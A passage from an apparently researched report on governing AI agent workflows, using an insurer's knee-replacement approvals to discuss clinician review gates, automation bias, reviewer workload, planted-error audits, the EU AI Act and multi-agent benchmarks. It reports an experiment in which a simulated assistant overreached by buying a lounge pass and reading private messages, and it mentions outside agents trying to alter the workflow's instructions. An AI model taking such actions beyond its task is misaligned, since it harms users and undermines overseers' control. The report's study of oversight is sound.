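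Even when all this holds, the limit applies only to the average error rate across all released answers. A rule with a 2% error rate overall could be wrong for 20% of patients with a rare disease. The average also counts every error equally, whether the error costs $50 or leads to an unnecessary operation. Cho and Sun leave to future work the question of which actions an AI may take on its own, so the insurer still has to decide which cases are serious enough to need a person.

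### The insurer's stopping rule

The insurer puts the stakes first, then the signs of uncertainty. It releases a decision only if neither applies and the case fits a rule that has passed a pilot:

```yaml
before: send_decision
ask_clinician_if_any:
  stakes:
    - the decision refuses any part of the request
    - the operation costs more than $50,000
  uncertainty:
    - a required record is still missing after one request
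    - sources conflict on a fact that a criterion depends on
    - the verifier abstains, or crashes twice
    - the review or the draft needs more than two attempts
    - the agent reports a problem with the procedure
    - the pilot had no cases of this operation or age group
  expired_pilot:
    - the agent, verifier or criteria differ from those in the pilot
release_if: every mandatory condition holds at both gates
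otherwise: ask_clinician
urgent_cases: go to the front of the clinician's queue
no_answer: keep holding the decision and alert the duty clinician
```

When the review of a routine knee replacement passes both gates on the first attempt, the approval goes straight to the surgeon. If the review needs a third attempt, the agent makes it, because a better draft saves the clinician time, but a clinician then decides. The case of the patient with the fractured knee goes to a clinician both because the draft is a refusal and because the agent has reported a problem with the criterion.

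The last line of the rule follows IMDA's advice to deny an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. Here the action is sending the decision, so if no clinician responds, the insurer must hold the decision and not refuse the operation. Holding the decision can still harm a patient who needs surgery soon, so the rule also alerts someone.

The pilot tests one release rule, on approvals that set off none of the other triggers. The insurer's break-even point was a 2.5% chance of error, so 59 approvals aren't enough. It needs 119 without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below that point, or a larger sample with a few errors allowed. A clinician decides every case until the pilot succeeds, and again whenever the insurer changes its agent, verifier or criteria, so the insurer has to budget for a new set of clinicians' labels with every upgrade.

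## What makes the human review more than a formality?

Sending a doubtful case to a clinician improves the outcome only if the clinician is able and willing to overrule the draft. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law requires many health plans to have a medical professional review every denial. It reports growing concern that these reviews aren't thorough enough to catch wrongful denials, and worries that insurers try to cut costs by pressing reviewers to follow an AI tool's recommendation.

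### What the clinician should see

A paused workflow should give the reviewer the decision it needs, the evidence on each side, whatever the verifier couldn't settle, and the effect of each possible answer. Suppose the review agent found no proof that the patient attended the booked physiotherapy and marked that criterion "unclear". The draft agent then wrote a refusal, and the verifier at the last gate abstained. The clinician's page might look like this:

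```yaml
show_first:
  decision: Has the patient done the six weeks of physiotherapy?
  request: Replacement of the right knee
  records: The complete file, with a search box
  your_view: { answer: null, reason: null }
show_after_your_view:
  draft: Refuse the operation for lack of proof of physiotherapy
  evidence_for_draft:
    - The clinic lists 12 booked sessions but no attendance (p. 88)
  evidence_against_draft:
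    - The surgeon mentions "the completed physiotherapy" (p. 121)
  unsettled: Attendance. The clinic hasn't sent its list.
  options:
    approve: The refusal goes to the surgeon today
    correct: Your finding replaces the agent's, and the agent redrafts
    reject: No refusal goes out, and you choose the next step
```

The insurer's page hides the draft until the clinician has recorded a view. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this because people agree more readily with a recommendation they see before forming their own opinion. Mello and colleagues want a stricter rule that professionals assess complex requests without any AI-made summary of the file or recommendation to deny. The page follows that rule only for the clinician's first answer, given before seeing the draft. It should therefore save both that answer and the one given afterward,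 so that an auditor can check how often clinicians switch to the draft's view and whether they were right to.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. When they read a long log of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that mattered. A new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The insurer can expect a better layout to save time, but it needs other ways to catch more errors.

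### Approval, correction, rejection and silence

The clinician's answer has to change what the workflow does:

| Clinician's response | What the workflow does |
|---|---|
| Approves the draft | Records who approved which version and sends exactly that version. If a new medical record arrives first, the approval lapses |
| Corrects a finding | Stores the new finding with the clinician as its source, reruns the later steps, and shows the clinician the new draft |
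| Rejects the draft | Sends nothing. The clinician approves the operation, requests the attendance list, or returns the case to the review agent with a reason |
| Doesn't answer | Keeps holding the decision, sends a reminder, and after a set time gives the case to another clinician |

Rejecting an AI finding should take as little effort as accepting it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that requiring reviewers to correct the AI errors they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The clinician should therefore be able to reject a finding with one click and a short reason, and leave the redrafting to the agent.

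A reviewer's silence shouldn't count as approval, because it doesn't show that anyone has read the case. Reviewers are also most likely to be silent when they are overloaded, so if drafts went out automatically after two days, the most unreviewed refusals would go out in busy weeks. AWS recommends automatically reassigning the task or notifying a person when a wait exceeds its limit, because otherwise the case stays stuck until someone notices.

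### Why careful reviewers pass bad work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

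The suggestions were staged, and a real product might be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. A lower error rate wouldn't necessarily help, because people tend to monitor reliable automation less closely. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people also defer more when an output is harder to check. Explanations don't reliably prevent this and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

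Checking an agent's finished work is closer to what the insurer's clinicians do. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 these defects, although the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

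Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the gap doesn't show that slower reading finds more errors. In two other tasks the agent's code visibly failed the checks, which seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

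The insurer's gates could have the same effect as the supplied checks. A clinician who sees every condition marked as met may stop looking for errors, even though the verifier can make the same mistakes as the agent.

Decision fatigue makes this worse over a working day, as repeated requests for approval turn review into a reflex. Over a longer period, reviewers can also lose skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they must step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". But theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence about agents is self-reported, so it doesn't establish how quickly a clinician's judgment would decline. Knowledge of the work does seem to matter. In the coding study, the six self-described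 beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and the seven advanced programmers resolved 57%, though these groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Twelve hours of review a day

Suppose the insurer handles 1,000 cases a day, escalates 12% of them, and allows six minutes for each:

1,000 × 0.12 × 6 minutes = 720 minutes = 12 hours

If its clinicians have 15 hours a day for reviews, they can manage 150 cases, which leaves some room for busy days. Now suppose the escalation rate doubles, perhaps because hospitals start using a new form that the agents misread:

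| Escalation rate | Cases a day | Hours needed | Backlog after five working days | Minutes per case if the team clears the queue anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 120 | 12 | None | 7.5 |
| 24% | 240 | 24 | 450 cases | 3.75 |

By the end of the week, a new case waits three working days before anyone opens it. Halving the reading time, as in the last column, is more dangerous because managers see no backlog to alert them to the problem. The public can't tell whether real insurers do this. In *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*, the trade outlet Becker's reports that the researchers criticize insurers for not disclosing how long people spend on files that end in a denial.

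Six minutes is also too short to review a refusal independently, because two hundred pages of records would leave less than two seconds a page. If 40 of the 120 escalated cases are refusals and each takes 20 minutes, the daily load rises from 12 hours to more than 21, which this team can't handle. Mello and colleagues accept that thorough review before a denial will save less time.

Upgrades are harder still, because the insurer's stopping rule sends every case to a clinician until a new agent has passed its pilot. At 1,000 cases a day and six minutes each, that would take 100 hours of review a day. The insurer should try the new version on a small share of cases while the old one handles the rest. The pilot needs 119 error-free approvals, which would take at least 12 hours to review, and the team can spread that work over several weeks.

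The choice of agent also affects the reviewers' workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At the insurer's volume and six minutes a case, that difference would be almost ten hours of review a day.

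### Controls on the review itself

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. When the queue exceeds it, the organisation has to slow the workflow, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. This is their most basic control, since the others achieve little if nobody has time to read. But slowing the workflow makes patients wait, so the insurer needs clinicians on call as well as a limit. The insurer also has to find the right limit by experiment, because a load that is safe for routine approvals may be far too high for refusals.

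The insurer's stopping rule already sorts cases by risk and puts urgent ones first. It could also schedule refusals for when clinicians are fresh.

Planted errors can test reviewers as well as verifiers. The insurer slips a faulty case into the queue and records whether the clinician catches it. Reid and colleagues also suggest reusing old cases for which experts have worked out the correct answer without time pressure. Refusals that patients later overturned on appeal would be good candidates. The software must prevent any planted decision from reaching a real patient.

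Planting errors in drafts is the most informative control because the usual statistics are ambiguous. If clinicians overrule fewer drafts each month, either the agents have improved or the clinicians have stopped checking, and planted errors help to show which. Measuring the catch rate precisely takes time, though. A clinician who gets one planted case every working day has seen 50 after ten weeks, and a measured catch rate of 80% would still be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

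Telling reviewers what they missed may also make them better. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Every participant got this feedback, so practice alone could explain the gain.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving a reviewer who misses an error a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could reuse to judge performance, and that people adapt to whatever gets measured. For example, a clinician whose employer tracks reading time can leave the page open without reading it. The insurer would do better to use the results to set workloads than to rank its staff.

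Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent, pause the workflow, withdraw access to a tool, or undo actions that haven't yet taken effect. Without it, a clinician who notices the same wrong finding in ten files can reject those ten but can't stop the agent from repeating it in an eleventh. Even with it, nobody can unsend a refusal that a patient has read. The authority is also of little use if exercising it hurts a clinician's career. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the output, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. At the insurer, clinicians' pay shouldn't depend on how many cases they close or how much money their refusals save.

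Finally, the organisation can reserve some cases for people to decide from start to finish. Reid and colleagues expect this to keep reviewers engaged and skilled and to produce useful training data. The benefit to skill is plausible, but they report no trial of it. If the insurer picked the cases at random and also ran its agents on them without showing clinicians the results, it could audit the agents by comparing the decisions. If it reserved only difficult cases, clinicians would get practice, but the insurer would learn little about how the agents handle ordinary ones.

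### Would fewer pauses make reviewers more careful?

Adding approvals can reduce scrutiny, because each one leaves reviewers less time and attention for the others. The usual remedy is to have the workflow pause less often and choose its pauses better. If the insurer could safely halve its 120 escalations, for example, the same clinicians would have 15 minutes for each case instead of 7.5.

It is less certain that people would use the extra time well. An experiment by Ting Yan (2026; not the Yan who wrote for Cognition), reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives some reason for doubt. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. For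 another group, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Who decided when to ask | Average requests for approval | Overreaching actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action needed approval | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model | 10.0 | 46.1% |
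| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The model chose its pauses well, asking for approval on all seven overreaching actions and only three others. People still approved nearly half of the overreaching actions. Those who wrote their own rules did worst, mostly because they set 81% of the rules to "ask" and then approved the requests.

The experiment is a limited test of the reply. Sessions took about 11 minutes, too short to cause the fatigue that fewer pauses should relieve. Participants may also have welcomed some of the overreach, since even in the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan assigned some participants to the rule-writing group without randomisation, to even out the group sizes.

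When reviewers are short of time, reducing the number of pauses therefore seems necessary for careful review, but not sufficient. If the insurer escalates fewer cases, it should plant errors in the remaining ones to check that clinicians catch more of them than before.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, human oversight will be a legal duty for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

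- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

None of this requires a person to approve every decision. The article is stricter only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For those systems, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

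These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already in use on the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An insurer operating in the EU would first have to establish whether its workflow counts as high-risk. If it does, the insurer may soon lose the exemption for existing systems, because it will probably keep changing its agents.

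The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias looks weak given the experimental evidence. Participants in the coding study knew the checks were incomplete and still missed most of the hidden defects. An insurer could train every clinician about automation bias and still give them only six minutes to review a two-hundred-page file. The requirement that people be able to oversee the system effectively is more demanding. The insurer could plant errors and record reading times to help show whether it meets that requirement.

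## Does this work in practice, and when is it the wrong choice?

The first three steps of the insurer's workflow match those of a real system. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment that helps clinicians obtain approvals from insurers. Its agents look up coverage, review medical necessity and identify risks, always in that order. Each agent chooses how to do its task but can't change the objective. A model scores the outputs, and experts check the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest. The study gives no error rate for this system. The system's developers often learn of mistakes late, through financial losses or delayed approvals.

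### What organisations have deployed

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, of which 14 were in production and six were pilots. They also received 306 survey responses and based their main analysis on the 86 that described systems in production or in a pilot.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used predefined workflows. Only one let its agent explore without such constraints, and that team confined the agent to a sandbox and tested the results rigorously. In the survey, 68% of the 60 respondents who answered the question said their agents ran fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. A step is a single action by an agent, so one medical-necessity review could take ten steps.

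Newer evidence on structure is similar, but the evidence on human control is mixed. Reid and colleagues consulted companies, including insurers, in mid-2026 and found that agents dealing with customers had narrow tasks and strict limits, and that often only one agent was active at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. But human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) studied workflows built with the automation tool n8n and found that most connect a model's output to an outside action without an explicit human step.

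Wide use shows that developers find workflows practical, but not that workflows are safe. Pan and colleagues looked for successful deployments, largely through their professional networks, so their study can't show how often similar designs failed. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of test tasks with known answers. Only 39% of surveyed teams compared their agents with existing software or with people doing the work. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that having an overseer doesn't make the oversight reliable.

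### Do several agents do better than one?

The insurer divides its work among four agents, which is a separate decision from having gates. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, tested six ways of combining agents against a single agent. All used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and the same scoring rules. They answered 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks, covering mathematics, reading, coding and following instructions, and the researchers repeated the whole test three times:

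| System | How it works | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent with tools | 76.7% | 23,700 |
| EvoAgent | Varies an agent's prompt and merges the answers | 79.7% | 30,000 |
| ChatEval | Three "experts" discuss the question in turn | 74.9% | 103,000 |
| LLM-Debate | Two agents debate and a third sums up | 74.7% | 33,000 |
| Jarvis | A controller assigns parts of the task | 69.3% | 8,700 |
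| CAMEL | One agent instructs another and gives feedback | 68.6% | 7,700 |
| AutoGen | One agent answers and a critic responds | 67.9% | 11,600 |

Only EvoAgent beat the single agent overall, and it used 27% more tokens. Performance relative to the single agent varied widely by task. ChatEval followed instructions correctly 85% of the time, compared with 63% for the single agent, but it solved only 4% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while the single agent solved 49%.

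Some of the losses happened after an agent had found the right answer. Fu and colleagues compared the first expert's answer with ChatEval's final output on 371 school mathematics problems. The discussion corrected 6 wrong answers and turned 36 right ones into wrong ones. In one problem, someone ate two pieces of fruit from 3 apples, 5 bananas and 6 oranges, leaving 12. The first and last experts to speak both answered 12, but the system's final output was 10. A program that compared the output with the experts' answers would have detected the change.

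AutoGen's critic resembles a verifier, but it had no tools, didn't directly receive all of the first agent's tool output, and couldn't accept or reject an answer. The two agents took turns for up to five rounds, and the system returned the last revision. The system's poor result therefore doesn't count against a gate that inspects the evidence and can stop the work.

Fu and colleagues also ran a team of agents in Claude Code, again using GPT-4.1, on the 165 research questions in the GAIA benchmark. A planner handed questions to a solver, a verifier checked the answers, and a writer saved them. The team answered 67% correctly, compared with 38% for the single agent and 47% for Jarvis, the best of the other systems. But the team ran in different software with different limits, and nobody tested it without the verifier, so the verifier's contribution is unknown.

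The team's records do show a weak handoff. The solver's instructions told it to send the verifier only the task's label, its answer and its reasoning. According to the paper's summary of one question, the team had to identify a work cited in a footnote, find two paintings based on it, and add up the paintings' years. The solver named Dante's *Inferno* and answered 23. Dante wrote in the fourteenth century, so the years of two such paintings must add up to more than 2,600. The verifier confirmed the answer anyway, and the writer saved it. A verifier that had to open the museum's entry for each painting would have had a much better chance of noticing the error.

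Groups of agents help with some work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared several group designs with a single agent. The groups did up to 80.8% better on financial reasoning that divides into separate parts, but up to 70.0% worse on planning in which each move depends on the last. Errors also spread more in groups without central verification. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), agents that discussed which medical trials to include made fewer of the errors typical of each single model, and a human reviewer decided the cases they flagged.

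Customer service produced the worst results for groups. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran about 7,950 conversations between agents and simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In the multi-agent version, one agent talked to the customer, another used the database, and a third advised on policy. This version did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other, and was about 28 percentage points worse on average. The number of wrongful database changes, which a policy adviser might have caught, did not measurably differ.

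The design seriously handicapped the planning agent by never showing it descriptions of the database tools. About three quarters of its orders to change the database weren't carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't run the full experiment with it. The policy adviser also couldn't block actions, so the experiment didn't test a gate.

The insurer should therefore test whether it needs four agents. A single agent could look up the coverage, review the records and draft the decision, with the same gates between those steps. It would keep the reasons behind its earlier findings, and the verifier would still be separate.

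### Two deployments with measured results

AskALCF answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow that examines the system's answers and determines who should fix the bad ones. One check tests whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer the question, and another tests whether the answer exists anywhere in the documentation. If the answer exists but the system didn't retrieve it, the case goes to the people responsible for search. If it doesn't exist, somebody has to write a new page.

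The first diagnosis comes from an ordered list of 28 rules. A model then searches the documentation itself and may disagree. It can overturn the diagnosis only if the rule behind it is one of seven kinds whose evidence the model can test independently. All other disagreements go to a person.

Jiang and colleagues applied the workflow to 2,174 answers. After they improved its rules and checks, the share of answers it couldn't diagnose fell from 41.4% to 14.2%. Its agreement with human experts rose from 108 to 123 of 150 cases, and from 35 to 40 on the 52 cases the researchers had set aside.

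Limiting the model's authority didn't make the diagnoses more accurate than trusting the model completely. In an earlier comparison on 45 held-out cases, both approaches agreed with the experts 71% of the time, compared with 64% for the rules alone. Letting the model decide whenever it was at least 80% confident gave 67% agreement. Jiang and colleagues chose the seven-rule limit because people can inspect it and it contains the damage if the model gets worse.

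People also approve every change to the documentation and every reply to a support ticket. This is useful because a repair can reduce one problem while worsening another, and somebody has to decide whether the trade is worthwhile. In one test, the researchers changed the assistant's prompt because it was asking users too many unnecessary questions. With one model, the number of cases in which it asked a question fell from 128 to 101 out of 288, but the number in which it failed to ask a necessary one rose from 4 to 9. The repairs have been tested only offline, so the study doesn't show that users now get better answers.

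*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) describes the deployment of a staged workflow to find web pages that might need medical, legal or editorial attention. The workflow processed 56,198 pages and sent 21,452 items to case review. At the insurer's figure of six minutes per case, those reviews would take about 2,145 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Möller presents the result as a list of priorities and doesn't estimate how many of the items contain errors.

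Neither study shows that a governed workflow makes better decisions than the same organisation would make without one. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, come closer to the comparison an insurer needs, although they replayed past cases rather than studying a live deployment. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. For each system, they looked for the cheapest rule for sending cases to a clinician that met a reliability target, then tested it on new cases.

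In this study, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were each right about 73% of the time on their own. People had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's work and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's to reach a target of only 76% accuracy, which is far too low for an insurer's refusals. An organisation that expects agents to remove most human review should test that assumption early.

### When are the checks worth their cost?

Pan and colleagues found that delay is often acceptable. Of the surveyed systems, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams could run their agents in the background. Interviewed teams also said that model charges were negligible compared with experts' pay. Delay matters much more in a phone call, where a one-minute gate would make the service useless.

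The full cost of a case includes the models, the human reviews and the mistakes that get through:

cost per case = *m* + *hR* + *eL*

Here *m* is the cost of running the models, *h* the share of cases that people review, *R* the cost of a review, *e* the share of cases that end in a wrong decision, and *L* the loss from each. Suppose a review costs $50 and the three designs below have these invented costs and error rates:

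| Design | Models | Reviewed | Wrong | Cost if an error loses $2,000 | Cost if an error loses $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no checks | $0.50 | 0% | 5% | $100.50 | $1.50 |
| Governed workflow | $3.00 | 12% | 1% | $29.00 | $9.20 |
| Clinician decides everything | $0 | 100% | 0.5% | $60.00 | $50.10 |

The workflow is cheaper than the unchecked agent once an error costs more than about $210. It is a bad choice for drafting internal memos, where a mistake wastes a few minutes of someone's time.

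The insurer also has to pay to build and maintain the workflow. If that costs $100,000 a year, the insurer needs about 1,400 cases a year to break even, since it saves $71.50 on each one. Maintenance can be expensive because a new model may break prompts and tests written for the old one. For this reason, one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had to keep running older models alongside newer ones.

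### Will stronger models make the structure unnecessary?

More capable models should make some of this structure unnecessary. Small steps and extra agents often compensate for a model that loses track of long tasks, and Schabert and Peters found that the more capable models were slightly less accurate when a server gave them one step at a time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* also found that groups of agents help less as the single agent improves. Yang and Shi put that study's threshold, above which groups stop helping, at about 45% accuracy for the single agent. Their own experiment couldn't establish whether the benefit shrinks with capability, but groups did worse than the single agent even where the threshold predicted a gain.

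Better models also reduce the value of checking. Suppose a new model cuts the error rates of both automated designs by 90%. With a $2,000 loss per error, the unchecked agent would cost $10.50 per case and the workflow $11. The insurer could then drop some of the checks on routine approvals. For refusals, where an error causes $50,000 of harm, the agent would still cost $250.50 per case and the workflow $59.

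The insurer has to measure the lower error rate before relying on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends that developers use performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This doesn't show that fewer interventions caused the better results, since the models and the users' skills may both have improved.

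Some parts of a workflow are necessary however accurate the agent is. The law may require a clinician to decide refusals, and a patient who appeals needs a record of the evidence.

### Work that doesn't fit a fixed path

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls how much an agent has to discover during a task "work openness". Closed work comes with the relevant documents, tools and rules already specified, while in open work the agent must find and interpret them as it goes.

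The steps for handling a knee replacement request are fairly predictable. They are harder to predict when an insurer wants to find out why clinicians have started overturning many more refusals of requests from one hospital. The cause might be a new form, a misread criterion, a change in the hospital's patients or a faulty model update. Each finding determines what to check next, so a fixed order would probably waste time on irrelevant steps and miss the important one.

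The insurer should let a model plan this investigation, perhaps by writing a dynamic workflow. The insurer can give the model read-only access to copies of the records and place a single gate at the end, where a person checks the evidence for the proposed cause. If the insurer then changes a criterion, that change should go through its normal approval process.

### Reliable because it does less

A narrow workflow can look safe because it passes the difficult cases to someone else. The strictest rule in Cho and Sun's financial study released only a quarter of the answers, and about 1% of those were wrong. Reid and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in companies, where tight limits make agents easier to control but less able to solve problems. In Yang and Shi's experiment, the multi-agent version often failed by running out of its token budget or doing nothing, and counting only harmful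 actions would make those failures look like caution.

This objection is a fair criticism of how organisations report their results, but only partly of the workflows themselves. Releasing a quarter of cases safely can still save a lot of work. But the insurer should report what happened to every request, including those it escalated, delayed or never finished. Otherwise a manager could improve the error rate by sending more cases to clinicians, which would make patients wait longer.

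It should also compare designs at the same error rate, as Chatrath and colleagues do. If two designs both keep wrong approvals below 1%, the better one completes more requests for the same money.

### Where the insurer's control ends

*CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in health-care administration, treats a request for approval as two workflows. The clinic's workflow has eight phases and continues until the insurer issues an authorisation number or the clinic has no appeals left. The insurer's has six stages, including reviews by a nurse and a physician. If both sides use agents, each has its own orchestrator, and neither controls the whole process.

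The insurer can't make the clinic's agent check the records before sending a request. It can't inspect that agent's instructions or logs, and it can't stop the agent from working. It can only decide what to accept, how to check it and how to respond. The Singapore Consensus recommends that whoever operates the orchestration layer keep oversight coherent across organisations. That is difficult to apply here because the two organisations have separate layers, with different owners and goals.

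Appeals could take up most of the insurer's review time. If the insurer refuses 40 requests a day and the clinics' agents appeal every one, 20-minute reviews would take more than 13 of the 15 hours a day that the insurer's clinicians have for all their reviews. Patients would then wait longer, even if every agent on both sides followed its own rules.

Reid and colleagues recommend agreements between the organisations. A shared format can require each request to specify which knee, but the two sides also need to agree on what fields such as "urgent" or "authorised" mean. They can test their agents together before connecting them and decide in advance who settles disputes. The insurer can't withdraw an approval on its own once the surgeon has relied on it, so a cancellation period helps correct mistakes, but only before the operation.

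These measures require a partner willing to sign an agreement. When an unknown agent contacts the insurer over the open internet, there may be no shared rules. Reid and colleagues advise distrusting such agents by default and verifying every interaction. The insurer can require proof of who sent a request, limit how often an agent may submit one, and treat everything the agent sends as unverified evidence. The insurer shouldn't let an outside agent's message change the workflow's instructions or permissions.

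### Choosing a design

| Design | When it fits | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain software | Someone can write down every rule, and the inputs have a fixed form | Checking that a patient's plan is active |
| One agent | The task needs interpretation, and a person can cheaply check or undo the result | Helping staff find a clause in a plan |
| Governed workflow | The task recurs, its main steps are known, errors are costly, and someone can state what counts as done | Deciding on a knee replacement |
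| A model that plans freely | Nobody knows the steps in advance, and the model can work without causing lasting harm | Investigating a rise in overturned refusals |

An organisation should start with plain software and add a model only for work that fixed rules can't handle. It should add more agents only if they outperform a single agent on the organisation's own cases, and add a verification gate where the expected loss from errors exceeds the cost of the check. If errors are costly but nobody can define a correct result, a governed workflow won't help much, because the verifier would have no clear standard to check against. In that case, a person should make the decision and use an agent only to gather material.

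Many jobs need a mixture. The insurer can use plain software to confirm the plan, one agent to do the review and write the draft, and gates before anything reaches the surgeon.

To choose between the remaining candidates, the insurer can set a maximum error rate for each kind of decision and run the candidates on the same past cases. It should also run the current process, which uses no agents, on those cases. For each design it would count the model charges, the clinicians' hours, the waiting time and the cases left unfinished. It would then take the design that does best on these measures while staying within the error limits, and test it on cases not used to choose it. If no automated design meets the error limit for refusals, clinicians should keep making those decisions from start to finish.
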